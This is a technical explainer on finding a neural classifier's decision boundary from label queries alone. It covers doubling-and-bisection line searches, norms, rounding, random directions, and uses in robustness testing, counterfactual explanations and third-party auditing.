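# Finding a neural classifier's decision boundary from its labels alone, and checking the search

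## The task: the nearest input with a different label

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns one label from a fixed list. In a neural classifier, a network computes a score for each label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. The inputs that get the same label make up that label's region. The classifier's decision boundaries are the surfaces where neighbouring regions meet and two labels tie for the top score.

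The distance from an input to the closest boundary is the size of the smallest change that would alter the classifier's label. Engineers use this distance to judge how fragile a model is. The change itself can also explain a single decision by showing what would have reversed it. Anyone who has the network's weights can look for the closest boundary with standard optimisation software. Outsiders can often only send inputs to the company that runs the model and read the labels it returns. They can still search by trying inputs until the label changes, but this takes more queries and gives a less certain result.

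### The formal problem

An input x is a list of n numbers, fₖ(x) is the score of label k, and c(x) is the label with the highest score. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) defines the boundary between labels i and j as the set of inputs where fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x) and no other score is greater. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines it only by fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x), which is enough for a model with two labels. With three or more, the second condition is needed because labels i and j can tie at 0.2 each while a third label scores 0.6, and c(x) does not change there.

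Let x₀ be the starting input, and call any input with a different label flipped. The task is to

minimise ‖x − x₀‖ over all inputs x with c(x) ≠ c(x₀),

where the double bars stand for a measure of distance. Read literally, this problem has no solution. Take any flipped input whose new label wins outright. The scores vary continuously, so the new label still wins at a point slightly closer to x₀, and there is always a nearer flipped input. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, make this complaint about earlier work on explanations. Their remedy is to aim at the boundary itself. A flip point is an input at which the two labels score equally, and for a two-label model whose scores z₁ and z₂ sum to 1 the problem becomes

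minimise ‖x̂ − x₀‖ subject to z₁(x̂) = 1/2.

This version does have a minimum, which is the boundary distance. Several flip points may lie at that distance from x₀, and flipped inputs can be found at distances arbitrarily close to it. The two versions differ only where the scores become equal and then separate again without changing order, which doesn't change the label. "The nearest flipped input" is therefore shorthand, but it is exact for stored images. An 8-bit pixel takes only 256 values, so there are finitely many possible images, and one of the flipped ones must be nearest.

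Regions of a neural classifier can bend in complicated ways, so finding the nearest input with a different label is a nonconvex problem. A search may settle on a boundary point that is closer than everything around it while a closer one exists elsewhere. In their 2019 paper, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran solvers from three software packages and one of their own on a 12-layer network that tells ships from planes. The solvers almost always converged to the same point, and for fewer than 5% of images one type of solver found a closer one. This is reassuring, but the test was relatively easy because the solvers had access to the scores and their slopes, and the network's inputs had only 200 numbers each, which Yousefzadeh and O'Leary acknowledge makes the true minimum easier to find.

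### Which distance

Which input is nearest depends on the norm, the rule that turns a list of changes into a single length. Let δ = x − x₀ be the list of changes. The L2 norm of δ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change.

Which input is nearest can depend on which of the two distance measures is used, even for an image of three grey pixels. Let x₀ = (0.50, 0.50, 0.50), where 0 is black and 1 is white, and suppose the inputs with a different label include A = (0.80, 0.50, 0.50) and B = (0.70, 0.70, 0.70).

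| Flipped input | Changes | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Input A, which alters one pixel a lot, is nearer under L2, while input B, which alters every pixel a little, is nearer under L-infinity. A boundary distance means very little unless its norm is given, especially for large inputs, because changing all n numbers in an input by the same amount gives an L2 length √n times the L-infinity length. For example, a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 0.01 gives an L-infinity length of 0.01 and an L2 length of about 0.55.

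In tables of personal data, age in years and income in euros have different units, so someone has to decide how many euros count as much as one year. That choice can change which input with a different label is nearest. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary leave it to practitioners who know the data.

### Weights, scores or labels

How much a search can achieve depends heavily on what the model's holder reveals. With the weights, a searcher can compute gradients, the rates at which each score responds to each number in the input, and use them to find the direction in which a rival label gains fastest. With only the scores, the searcher has to probe for that direction, but each probe still gives some information. If making a photograph of a ship slightly brighter lowers the "ship" score from 0.93 to 0.90, the change evidently helped, even though the label stayed the same. With only the labels, the searcher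 would see "ship" both times and couldn't tell a helpful change from a useless one until the label flipped.

The names for these levels of access are used inconsistently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, files both scores and labels under "black-box" and separates them as score-based and decision-based methods. Its "gray-box" covers partial knowledge, for example of the network's architecture without its parameters. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports that "gray-box" often means access to scores, and that some people apply "white-box" to logits, the raw scores before the network converts them to probabilities, even when the parameters are hidden. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations, under a definition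 that covers any visible output. An auditor who reports "black-box access" may therefore have had scores or only labels, which makes a large difference to a boundary search. *Label Forensics* (2025), which studies text classifiers, specifies that its investigator receives hard labels, with no scores, logits or gradients. A search with that access is measured in label queries. A label query is one request that sends an input to the classifier and receives only its top label, and the query budget is the number of label queries allowed for one starting input.

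Checking where the label changes is useful even when the weights are available. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested a common shortcut that uses the gradient at x₀ to estimate the distance to the boundary without locating it. For distances above 0.01, the estimate was too small, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. They also searched along the gradient's direction for the actual crossing. On average, it was 1.06 times as far from x₀ as the closest flip point they had found, although for 7% of the images the line left the set of valid images before reaching a crossing. Finding a crossing along a given line requires only labels, but this method used the weights to choose the line, so a label-only search needs another way to choose a good direction.

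### A bracket instead of a point

If a label-only search ends exactly on the decision boundary, nobody can tell this from a single label query. When two scores tie, the classifier still has to return a label, so it applies a fixed rule and returns one of the two. It returns the same label for inputs deep inside that label's region.

Two queries can bracket a boundary point. Suppose input a has the starting label i and input b has a different label. The margin, which is the score of i minus the best score among the other labels, is positive at a and negative at b. It varies continuously, so it must equal zero somewhere on the line between them. A query at the midpoint shows which half still has a label change inside it, and each further query halves the width again, so the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the precision. The width never reaches zero, so the searcher picks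 a tolerance, the width at which to stop, and reports the two ends of the final bracket.

Sin and Toutounchian (2025), in *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, build a method for explaining medical predictions on this procedure. They pair data points that the model places in different classes and halve the segment between them until the bracket is narrower than 0.001 of the segment's original length, which takes ten queries. For two points 20 units apart, the final bracket is still almost 0.02 units wide. The "boundary point" that the procedure returns is the last midpoint it queried, which has a label like any other input. *ABLE* (2025), another explanation method, keeps pairs from both sides of the boundary and works from those.

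The flipped end of a bracket gives an upper bound on the boundary distance, because it is a flipped input at a known distance from x₀, but the unflipped end gives no lower bound. A closer flipped input may lie in another direction, and ruling that out takes a different kind of argument. One may even lie on the same line. A direction's radius is the distance from x₀ to the first label change along it, and a bracket might enclose a later change. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that 11% of the straight lines they drew between pairs of correctly classified ship pictures passed outside the "ship" region.

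### What the distance is for

Robustness testing places the highest demands on the search, because the boundary distance is the size of the smallest disturbance that changes the model's label, and a search that stops too far out makes the model look more robust than it is. For one image, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found a flip point at an L2 distance of 0.178, while a standard method that looks for a misclassified image within a distance of 0.5 returned one at 0.494. For another image, the closest flip point they found was at 2.14, well beyond the standard method's limit, so that method could not have found one. Paiton and colleagues, who had full access to their networks, measured boundary distances around 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that how a network had learned mattered much more than its architecture or accuracy. Comparing networks this way requires many starting inputs and the same norm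 throughout.

A counterfactual explanation tells a person which small change in the facts would have reversed a decision, and the mathematically nearest point may be useless for this. In their 2020 paper, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary give the example of a model that recommends against bail for an unemployed man of 40 with two prior arrests. Having a job would not have changed the recommendation, but being 54 or having a clean record would have. The smallest combined change was being 45 with one prior arrest. People can't change their age, so practical methods restrict which features may vary. Sin and Toutounchian, for example, discard candidates that alter fixed attributes such as age or sex. This gives up some nearness for a usable answer. It can also make the search much easier, since with a single free feature it only requires bracketing the boundary along one line.

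European law gives such explanations some standing. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in the case of a woman who was refused a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit assessment. The judges held that a complex formula would not satisfy her right to an explanation, but that the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result". They did not require this form of explanation or ask for the smallest such variation.

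The third use is auditing a model that someone else holds. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how companies resist giving auditors access to a model's internals because they fear for trade secrets and private data. Pitsiorlas and colleagues consider a credit-approval system whose auditor can submit applicant profiles and observe decisions, at a cost per query, and must judge whether approval rates differ too much between groups. The auditor can estimate these rates by counting labels, but boundary distances can show a disparity that the counts miss. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary propose to pair each applicant with an otherwise identical one of the opposite gender and compare their distances to the boundary, since both may be refused even when one is very close to approval. The comparison is fair only if both searches use the same norm, tolerance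 and query budget.

How much an audit can find from queries alone is partly an open question, but a recent result from Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, is encouraging. They trained eight models on data from a stroke trial and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, then audited all 32 through a tool that returned only predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written by people who knew what kinds of flaw to expect found all 24. The language model also raised many false or trivial alarms, and 60% of its checkable reports failed a test fixed in advance. Giving it the weights of two of the networks barely improved its descriptions of them.

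However, the tool returned log-odds, which are scores. One kind of flaw lowered the log-odds by 1 for a subgroup of patients. If the tool had returned only "high risk" or "low risk", with the cutoff at 50%, that flaw would have changed the label only for patients whose original risk was between 50% and about 73%. For everyone else in the subgroup, the flaw would only have moved the boundary, and an auditor with labels alone would have had to search for that boundary.

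### Searcher, provider and checker

The credit case before the Court of Justice also shows why a search result needs checking. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the company sent the woman information showing that her credit standing was very good, although the profiling actually used had marked her as not creditworthy. She could not have discovered this from the explanation itself.

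| Role | Task | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Chooses the inputs, spends the query budget, writes the log | Every input sent and every label returned | Weights, gradients, scores |
| Provider | Holds the model and answers label queries | Weights, scores, every query that arrives | The searcher's plan, except as the queries betray it |
| Checker | Verifies the log | The log, and sometimes the answers to a few label queries of its own | Weights, and the search as it happened |

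Either the searcher or the provider can make the record unreliable. The searcher might invent answers, or run many searches and report the most convenient. The provider might answer a query with the label of some other input. Goyal and colleagues simulated this kind of cheating by the provider on 1,500 small classifiers and found that access to the network's inner layers was decisive for detecting it. Someone who sees only labels does not have that access.

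One organisation can be both searcher and provider, as when an internal team publishes boundary distances for its own model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams may have full access to a model, while outside researchers often have to query it from outside. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) starts from a similar arrangement, in which the model's owner performs the many evaluations behind a public claim and an auditor performs far fewer. When one party fills both roles, the checker has to consider that it could have altered both the questions and the answers.

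## Finding the label change along one direction

A label-only search uses most of its queries to measure, in one direction after another, how far it can move from x₀ in a straight line before the label changes. Each direction d is a list of n numbers whose length in the chosen norm is 1. The points on the ray are x₀ + s·d, where s is the distance from x₀, and the radius r is the smallest s at which the label changes.

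### Growing steps, then bisection

Before the first query, the searcher doesn't know the scale of r, the distance to the label change, which could be 0.02 or 20. The searcher therefore starts with a small step s₀ and multiplies it by a growth factor g after each query that returns the original label. The first query that returns a different label completes a bracket around r, and bisection narrows this bracket to the tolerance t.

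```
given: x0, direction d, first step s0, growth factor g > 1,
       tolerance t, largest distance s_max

i  = label(x0)
lo = 0
s  = min(s0, s_max)
while label(x0 + s*d) = i:
    if s = s_max: return "no flip found up to s_max"
    lo = s
    s  = min(g*s, s_max)
hi = s

while hi - lo > t:
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2
    if label(x0 + mid*d) = i:  lo = mid
    else:                      hi = mid
return lo, hi
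```

The limit s_max stops the first loop from running forever on a ray where the label never changes. Getting the label of x₀ takes one query, which the counts below leave out because the same query serves every direction from x₀.

The cost follows from the list of steps s₀, s₀g, s₀g² and so on. Suppose that the label changes once, at r, that it stays changed, and that the point at r itself counts as flipped. The growing phase stops at the smallest whole number k for which s₀gᵏ ≥ r. That number is log_g(r/s₀) rounded up, and since the numbering starts at zero, the phase takes

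⌈log_g(r/s₀)⌉ + 1 queries.

If r is smaller than s₀, the first query is already flipped and the phase takes one. Bisection halves the bracket's width w with each query, so it needs

⌈log₂(w/t)⌉ queries.

The bracket runs from s₀gᵏ⁻¹, which is less than r, to g times that value, so its width is less than (g − 1)r. With doubling (g = 2), the bracket is always narrower than the radius.

With s₀ = 0.01, g = 2, t = 0.001 and a ray whose label changes at 1.703, the growing phase tests 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32, 0.64, 1.28 and 2.56, and only the ninth point has a flipped label. The bracket from 1.28 to 2.56 is 1.28 wide, so bisection needs ⌈log₂(1.28/0.001)⌉ = 11 queries. They fall at 1.92, 1.60, 1.76, 1.68, 1.72, 1.70, 1.71, 1.705, 1.7025, 1.70375 and 1.703125. The 20 queries in total place the label change between 1.7025 and 1.703125. The distance to report is the upper end, where the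 label is flipped.

### Searching a table with no end

The procedure is older than its use on classifiers. *An Almost Optimal Algorithm for Unbounded Searching* (Bentley and Yao, 1975; journal version 1976) considers an infinite sorted table whose entries give one answer before position n and another from n onwards. The task is to find n with as few look-ups as possible. A ray cut into small equal steps is such a table, provided that its label changes only once. One use that Bentley and Yao list is finding the workload at which a system breaks, which is close to what a robustness test does.

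If the label first changes at position n, checking the entries one by one takes n look-ups. Doubling the position until the label changes and then bisecting takes 2⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. At a resolution of 0.001, the radius of 1.703 is position 1,703, so the first method takes 1,703 look-ups and the second takes 21.

Bentley and Yao also found a way to speed up the growing phase. Doubling tries the powers of two in order until it finds the right one. This is also a search through a sorted list, so the searcher can apply doubling and bisection to the exponents. Doing so cuts the total from 21 look-ups to 17 for position 1,703. Bentley and Yao proved that no method can do much better for all n, and Beigel later showed that their lower bound is essentially the best possible.

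The nested version is a poor choice for classifiers, though. In this example it tests positions 1, 7, 127 and 32,767, so it jumps from a distance of 0.127 to almost 33. This saves four queries but skips nearly everything of interest on the ray, and a distance of 33 may be far outside the range of valid inputs.

### Fixed steps, and starting from a flipped point

A fixed-step line search tests s = h, 2h, 3h and so on until the label changes. It takes ⌈r/h⌉ queries to find a bracket of width h, which bisection can then narrow. On the example ray, steps of 0.01 take 171 queries to reach 1.71, and bisection takes another 4 to reach the tolerance, for a total of 175.

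That is nearly nine times as many queries as doubling needs, but fixed steps give the same resolution everywhere, and someone testing a model on their own machine can easily make the extra queries. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, used steps of 0.05 to compare where different models place their boundaries. For one pair of networks trained on handwritten digits, the average L2 distance to the first network's boundary was 1.64, which takes about 33 steps. This search overstates the distance by up to one step, or 0.05. The gap between the two networks' boundaries averaged 0.32, so for a single picture the error could be a noticeable part of the measured gap.

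In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) take fixed steps until the label changes, then bisect the last step. They also suggest pointing the ray at a known input from another class, which limits the number of steps.

If the searcher already knows a flipped point on the ray, it can skip the stepping and bisect immediately. For a known point at a distance of 10 on the example ray, one query confirms the label and ⌈log₂ 10,000⌉ = 14 more narrow the bracket, for a total of 15. This procedure uses the fewest queries of the three here, and it saves the most when the known point is close. It suits directions that the searcher chose by drawing a line from x₀ to another data point. Doubling suits a direction for which no flipped point is known and r might have any order of magnitude. Fixed steps make sense when the searcher can easily make many queries or must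 not miss a label change of known minimum length.

### Flipped stretches between the steps

All the counts so far assume one label change. Suppose the example ray is also flipped from 0.70 to 0.90, then has the starting label again until 1.703. Doubling tests 0.64 and 1.28, receives the starting label both times, and eventually reports 1.703. That is 2.4 times the true radius of 0.70, and none of the 20 answers reveals the error. Bisection from the point at 10 also misses the change at 0.70. It tests 5 and 2.5, which are flipped, then 1.25, which is not, and after that it searches only beyond 1.25.

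Smaller growth factors prevent this for any stretch that is long enough relative to its distance from x₀. Let the ray be flipped everywhere from a to b, with a ≥ s₀ and b/a ≥ g, and let s_max lie beyond b. Then the growing steps cannot jump over the stretch:

1. Let k be the smallest whole number with s₀gᵏ ≥ a.
2. If k = 0, then s₀ ≥ a. Since a ≥ s₀ as well, s₀ equals a and the first test lands on the stretch.
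3. If k is 1 or more, the previous test was at s₀gᵏ⁻¹ < a. Multiplying by g gives s₀gᵏ < ga ≤ b, so test k lands between a and b.
4. The only way for the search not to reach test k is to meet another flipped point earlier, which is even closer to x₀.

The reported distance is also reliable in this case. If the growing phase stops inside the stretch, every point between a and the upper end of the bracket is flipped. Bisection then never moves the lower end past a, so the upper end finishes less than t beyond a. The search may still miss a narrower flipped stretch closer to x₀.

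For the stretch from 0.70 to 0.90, the ratio b/a is about 1.29. With g = 1.1, the 45th query falls just short of the stretch at 0.663, and the 46th lands inside it at 0.729. The proof allows larger steps than this. With g = 1.25, which is also below 1.29, the search lands inside the stretch on its 21st query. The table gives the number of queries each phase uses on both versions of the ray.

| Procedure | Queries, one change at 1.703 | Queries, also flipped from 0.70 to 0.90 | Radius found in the second case |
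|---|---|---|---|
| Growing, g = 2 | 9 + 11 = 20 | 9 + 11 = 20 | 1.703 |
| Growing, g = 1.25 | 25 + 9 = 34 | 21 + 8 = 29 | 0.70 |
| Growing, g = 1.1 | 55 + 8 = 63 | 46 + 7 = 53 | 0.70 |
| Fixed steps of 0.01 | 171 + 4 = 175 | 70 + 4 = 74 | 0.70 |
| Fixed steps of 0.2 | 9 + 8 = 17 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 0.70 |
| Bisection from a flipped point at 10 | 1 + 14 = 15 | 1 + 14 = 15 | 1.703 |

Fixed steps of 0.2 look best here only because that step size happens to suit this ray. They are certain to hit any stretch with a different label that is at least 0.2 long, at any distance. But if the label changed at a distance of 20, they would need 100 queries to bracket the change, while doubling would need 12.

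The condition b/a ≥ g guarantees a hit, but a coarser search can also hit the stretch from 0.70 to 0.90 by luck. Steps that triple from 0.01 land on 0.81 at the fifth query, and steps that double from 0.0125 land on 0.80 at the seventh. A searcher could therefore repeat the doubling with a random first step each time. If that step is drawn from between 0.01 and 0.02, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, one pass hits the stretch with probability log₂(0.90/0.70), or about 36%. Five passes would use around 45 queries and still miss it about one time in ten, so a smaller g is more efficient.

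How much this matters depends on how often rays in practice leave a region and come back. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that some do, on lines between pictures of ships. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) warn in a footnote to *Sign-OPT* that bisection works only in a small local region and that in general a fine-grained search has to come first. Before relying on large steps, a searcher can check the model, for instance by taking small fixed steps along a few dozen rays and counting how often they return to a region they left.

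Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, used a similar search to find where a verifier's verdict changes. Their verifier uses the network's weights to try to prove that no input in a given region changes the label, splitting the problem into ever smaller parts. Along each chain of splits, the verdict should switch once from "unproved" to "proved", and they look for the switch with growing steps and bisection. Before relying on this assumption, they measured how often the verifier's score rose steadily along a chain. It did for 97% to 99% of the chains on four of their five networks, but for only 72% on the fifth. Most interruptions in the rise were brief. These figures don't apply to rays through input space, but they show how much the reliability of such an assumption can vary between networks.

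With more than two labels, the label at the flipped end may also differ from the one just across the boundary. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) added increasing amounts of random noise to a picture of a goldfinch that had been altered so that a network classified it as an indigo bunting. As the noise grew, "goldfinch" became the most common label for a while before other labels replaced it. The noise was in all directions rather than along one ray, but a ray can also cross several regions. The pseudocode handles such rays correctly because it only checks whether the label differs from that of x₀, but the searcher should take the new label from the final bracket, not from the first flipped answer.

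Both phases also assume that the same input always gets the same label. *An Almost Optimal Algorithm for Unbounded Search with Noisy Information*, by Gan, Wirth and Zhang, covers the case where answers can be wrong.

### Choosing the first step, the growth factor and the tolerance

The first step, s₀, can be small because the search doubles its step, so halving s₀ adds only one query. A small s₀ also shortens the part of the ray that the proof does not cover, since the search never queries between 0 and s₀ if the label at s₀ is unflipped.

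The growth factor sets a tradeoff between the number of queries and the length of flipped stretch that the search can miss. Doubling doesn't take the fewest queries. On the ray with one change, g = 4 takes 5 + 11 = 16 queries, and g = 10 takes 4 + 14 = 18 because its wider bracket offsets part of the saving. Raising the factor above 2 therefore saves at most a few queries, and it lets the search miss longer stretches. Lowering the factor steadily increases the number of growing steps, which is proportional to 1/ln g. Setting g = 1.25 detects every flipped stretch whose far end is at least 25% further out than its near end, but takes about three times as many growing steps as doubling.

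A search can start from the radius just measured in a nearby direction. Cheng and colleagues (2018) begin at that radius and grow it by 1% at a time if the point there is unflipped, or shrink it by 1% at a time if it is flipped. If the previous radius was 1.703 and the new one is 1.75, the search tests 1.703, 1.720, 1.737 and 1.755, then bisects a bracket 0.017 wide in five queries. That makes 9 queries, where a fresh search with doubling would take 20. The advantage disappears if the radius has changed a lot. If it had halved, the shrinking alone would have taken about 70 queries. And when the point at the previous radius is unflipped, the search only tests larger radii, so it misses any flipped stretch nearer to x₀.

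Published tolerances vary widely. *ADBA* (2024), a label-only method for images, reports that earlier methods measure each direction to an accuracy of up to 0.001, and argues that this takes too many queries. A single direction needs few queries at this accuracy, but the total grows large over thousands of directions. Sin and Toutounchian use the same value and also cap the number of halvings. Bell and colleagues bisect between two images to machine precision, which takes about 50 halvings in double-precision arithmetic.

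The right tolerance depends on what the radius is for. Each halving of t takes one query, so a searcher who only needs to know r to within 1% can stop at most seven queries after doubling has found a bracket. Estimating how r changes when the direction turns slightly requires a smaller tolerance, because the estimate depends on the difference between two nearly equal radii. If the tolerance is larger than that difference, the estimate is mostly rounding error. Cheng and colleagues prove that their 2018 method converges if the error in each radius is small enough compared with the size of the turn.

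*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods, RayS and ADBA, that use the L-infinity norm and directions that move every pixel up or down by the same amount. RayS bisects to find a precise radius for each direction, whereas ADBA tests two directions at one shared radius. ADBA starts with a radius of 1, the largest possible for pixels between 0 and 1, and shrinks it. It stops when one of the directions no longer changes the label, or after a set number of steps, for example eight.

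### The limits of the valid range

If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, a ray from input x₀ in direction d stays in the valid range only until one pixel reaches a limit. Pixel j reaches its limit at distance (1 − x₀ⱼ)/dⱼ if the direction brightens it, and at x₀ⱼ/|dⱼ| if the direction darkens it. The ray ends at the smallest of these distances. If a photograph contains a fully white pixel, this distance is zero for any direction that brightens that pixel.

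Searchers therefore often clip pixel values, keeping a pixel at its limit while the others continue to change. The distance from x₀ is then less than s. For example, a search might start from the three-pixel image (0.50, 0.50, 0.90) and brighten all three pixels equally. At s = 0.60, each pixel should have risen by 0.346, but the third can only rise by 0.10. The image sent to the classifier is (0.846, 0.846, 1.00), and its L2 distance from x₀ is 0.50. Reporting s would overstate the distance by a fifth, so the distance should be calculated from the image sent. The procedure still works because no pixel moves back towards its starting value as s grows, so a later point on the clipped path is never closer to x₀ than an earlier one. The proof about missed stretches also holds with a and b as values of s.

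Points on the line segment between x₀ and another valid input don't need clipping, because each pixel stays between its values at the two ends. This is another reason to start the bisection from an input already known to have a different label.

Tables of personal data have other limits. Debts can't be negative and a count of prior arrests has to be a whole number. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, project every proposed change back to valid ranges and whole numbers. They increase the size of random changes until the label flips, keep the last unflipped input and the first flipped one, and bisect between them. Because the changes are random, the two inputs generally don't lie on the same ray from x₀, so the search finds a valid boundary point but not the radius along any chosen direction.

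### Rounding

The 256 values of an 8-bit pixel are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. If the provider accepts only 8-bit images, the searcher has to round every point on the ray to these values, and small steps may not change the image at all. For example, a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers. If the direction raises them all equally and none are clipped, an L2 step of 0.01 changes each number by 0.00018, which rounds to zero, so the query sends x₀ again. The same happens at 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. At 0.16 every number rises by one level, and the actual distance is 0.217. At 0.32 the rounded image is the same as at 0.16, so only one of the first six queries sends a new image.

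Other directions waste fewer queries because their pixels don't all cross a level at once, but the rounded points no longer lie on the line. Rounding moves each number by up to 1/510, so a point with 3,072 numbers can shift by as much as 0.109 in L2 distance, over a hundred times the tolerance of 0.001 in the worked example. Near the boundary, such shifts can make the label flip back and forth along a ray that crosses the boundary only once. If the searcher bisects with unrounded numbers and rounds only the final point, that point may also return to the starting label, leaving both ends of the bracket with the same label.

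The remedy is to round each point before querying it. The searcher skips any rounded input whose label is already known, computes distances using the rounded inputs, and reports the closest queried input whose label flipped. Bisection can stop once every point between the two ends rounds to an input that has already been tested. For a single whole-number feature, this gives an exact answer without needing a tolerance. If a model's recommendation changes at age 54, the search ends with 53 and 54.

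Some researchers deliberately leave values unrounded. Tramèr and colleagues measured boundaries for a malware detector whose features are all either 0 or 1, and they kept fractional values because rounding would have made their line search too coarse. Sin and Toutounchian treat categories such as type of chest pain as decimal numbers when looking for boundary points. Leaving values unrounded is reasonable for comparing where two models place their boundaries, but it doesn't work for telling someone what would have changed a decision about them, because nobody has a category between two others.

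### Rays that never flip

Some rays keep the starting label all the way to the edge of the valid range. Two valid CIFAR-10 images are at most √3,072, or about 55.4, apart in L2 distance. Doubling from 0.01 tests 13 distances up to 40.96 and then s_max = 55.4, so the search stops after 14 queries. The correct entry in the results is "no flip found up to s_max", because the search tested only 14 points and the label may change and change back between any two of them.

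A search along a random direction is the most likely to find no label change. Tramèr and colleagues found that boundaries were further away in random directions than in directions towards a picture of another class. The initial search in Cheng and colleagues' 2018 paper avoids this problem by moving towards an input with a different label, since the label must change somewhere between the two inputs.

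Once the search has found a flipped input at distance D along some direction, a ray that flips only beyond D is no longer useful, so the searcher can set s_max = D. With D = 1.703, doubling stops after 9 queries on a ray that stays unflipped, but a single query at D rejects most such rays.

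## Choosing directions and sharing queries among them

Bisection can measure the radius along one direction to any desired precision. But the boundary distance is the smallest radius over all directions, and a search can only try some of them. For large inputs, the choice of directions affects the result far more than the bisection tolerance does.

### Random directions in many dimensions

To make every direction equally likely, the searcher draws n independent numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then divides each by the L2 length of the whole list. This works because the probability density of such a list depends only on its L2 length. Drawing each number uniformly between −1 and 1 would favour the diagonals. With two numbers, directions near a diagonal would come up twice as often as directions near an axis.

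Suppose that the boundary is flat and lies at a distance ρ from x₀, and let u be the direction that points straight at it. Moving a distance s along another direction d brings the input closer to the boundary by s·cos θ, where θ is the angle between d and u. The label changes when this equals ρ, so the radius is

r = ρ / cos θ.

If cos θ is zero or negative, the ray never reaches the boundary. This happens for half of all directions, and in almost every such case the opposite ray crosses the boundary.

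We can find the typical size of cos θ by choosing coordinates in which u lies along the first axis. Then cos θ is the first of the n numbers in d. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, and the numbers all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/n. The cosine has mean 0 by symmetry, so its variance is also 1/n. For large n, its distribution is close to a Gaussian.

For a CIFAR-10 picture, n is 3,072 and the standard deviation of the cosine is only 0.018. Among the rays that cross the boundary at all, the median radius is 82 times the boundary distance. Trying more directions helps, but slowly:

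| Random directions tried | Largest cosine, in standard deviations | Shortest radius, as a multiple of the boundary distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 36 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 11 |

Reporting the shortest radius from 1,000 random directions would make this model look about 17 times more robust than it is. Trying more random directions can't realistically fix this, because a radius within twice the boundary distance requires a cosine of at least 0.5, and fewer than one random direction in 10¹⁹⁰ has one. The search is much easier on small inputs. For a table with 30 features, the best of 1,000 random directions typically has a radius about 1.8 times the boundary distance.

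These figures depend on the boundary being flat or nearly flat. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that the radius along a random direction is still of the order of √n times the boundary distance if the boundary curves little enough. They measure curvature by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. For single random directions, their proof needs balls with a radius of at least 5n times the boundary distance, which is over 15,000 times that distance for CIFAR-10. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives the same √n scaling for nonlinear classifiers whose boundary is approximately flat near the input.

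Even slight curvature in the boundary can make random rays miss it. Suppose the flipped region is a ball of radius R whose nearest point is at distance ρ. A ray at angle θ to the direction of that point hits the ball only if sin θ is at most R/(R + ρ). If R is less than about 580 times ρ, 1,000 random rays in 3,072 dimensions will usually all miss. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries of normally trained networks tend to curve away from nearby images, so the factor of 17 may be optimistic for those networks.

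### Directions that rely on some prior knowledge

A searcher can aim at an input with a different label, but the radius in that direction may still be long. If x₀ is a distance ρ from a flat boundary, and the other input is a distance L from x₀ and lies h beyond the boundary, the radius is Lρ/(ρ + h). With L = 10 and both ρ and h equal to 0.1, the radius is 5, or 50 times the boundary distance. The best targets are therefore close to x₀ but deep inside their own region. Tramèr and colleagues found that directions towards another class tend to work better than random ones. However, the searcher has only one such direction for each differently labelled input, and these directions may lead to an unusual part of the boundary. Paiton and colleagues measured less curvature at boundary points between two test images than at boundary points close to one image.

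Another option is to draw directions from a subspace with only m dimensions. For photographs, the searcher might allow only smooth patterns, on the assumption that the model responds to them more than to fine noise. Requiring every pixel in a 4 × 4 block of a CIFAR-10 picture to change equally, for example, leaves 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 free numbers. Let q be the share of u's squared length that lies in the subspace. If the boundary is flat, the closest boundary point within the subspace is at ρ/√q, and the best of many random directions within it has a radius of about

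ρ√m / (z√q),

where z is the number of standard deviations from the table. If a quarter of u's squared length lies in the 192-dimensional subspace, the best of 1,000 directions is about 9 times too far instead of 17. But if the subspace is itself random, q averages m/n, the m cancels out and the factor is 17 again. A random direction in a random subspace is just a random direction.

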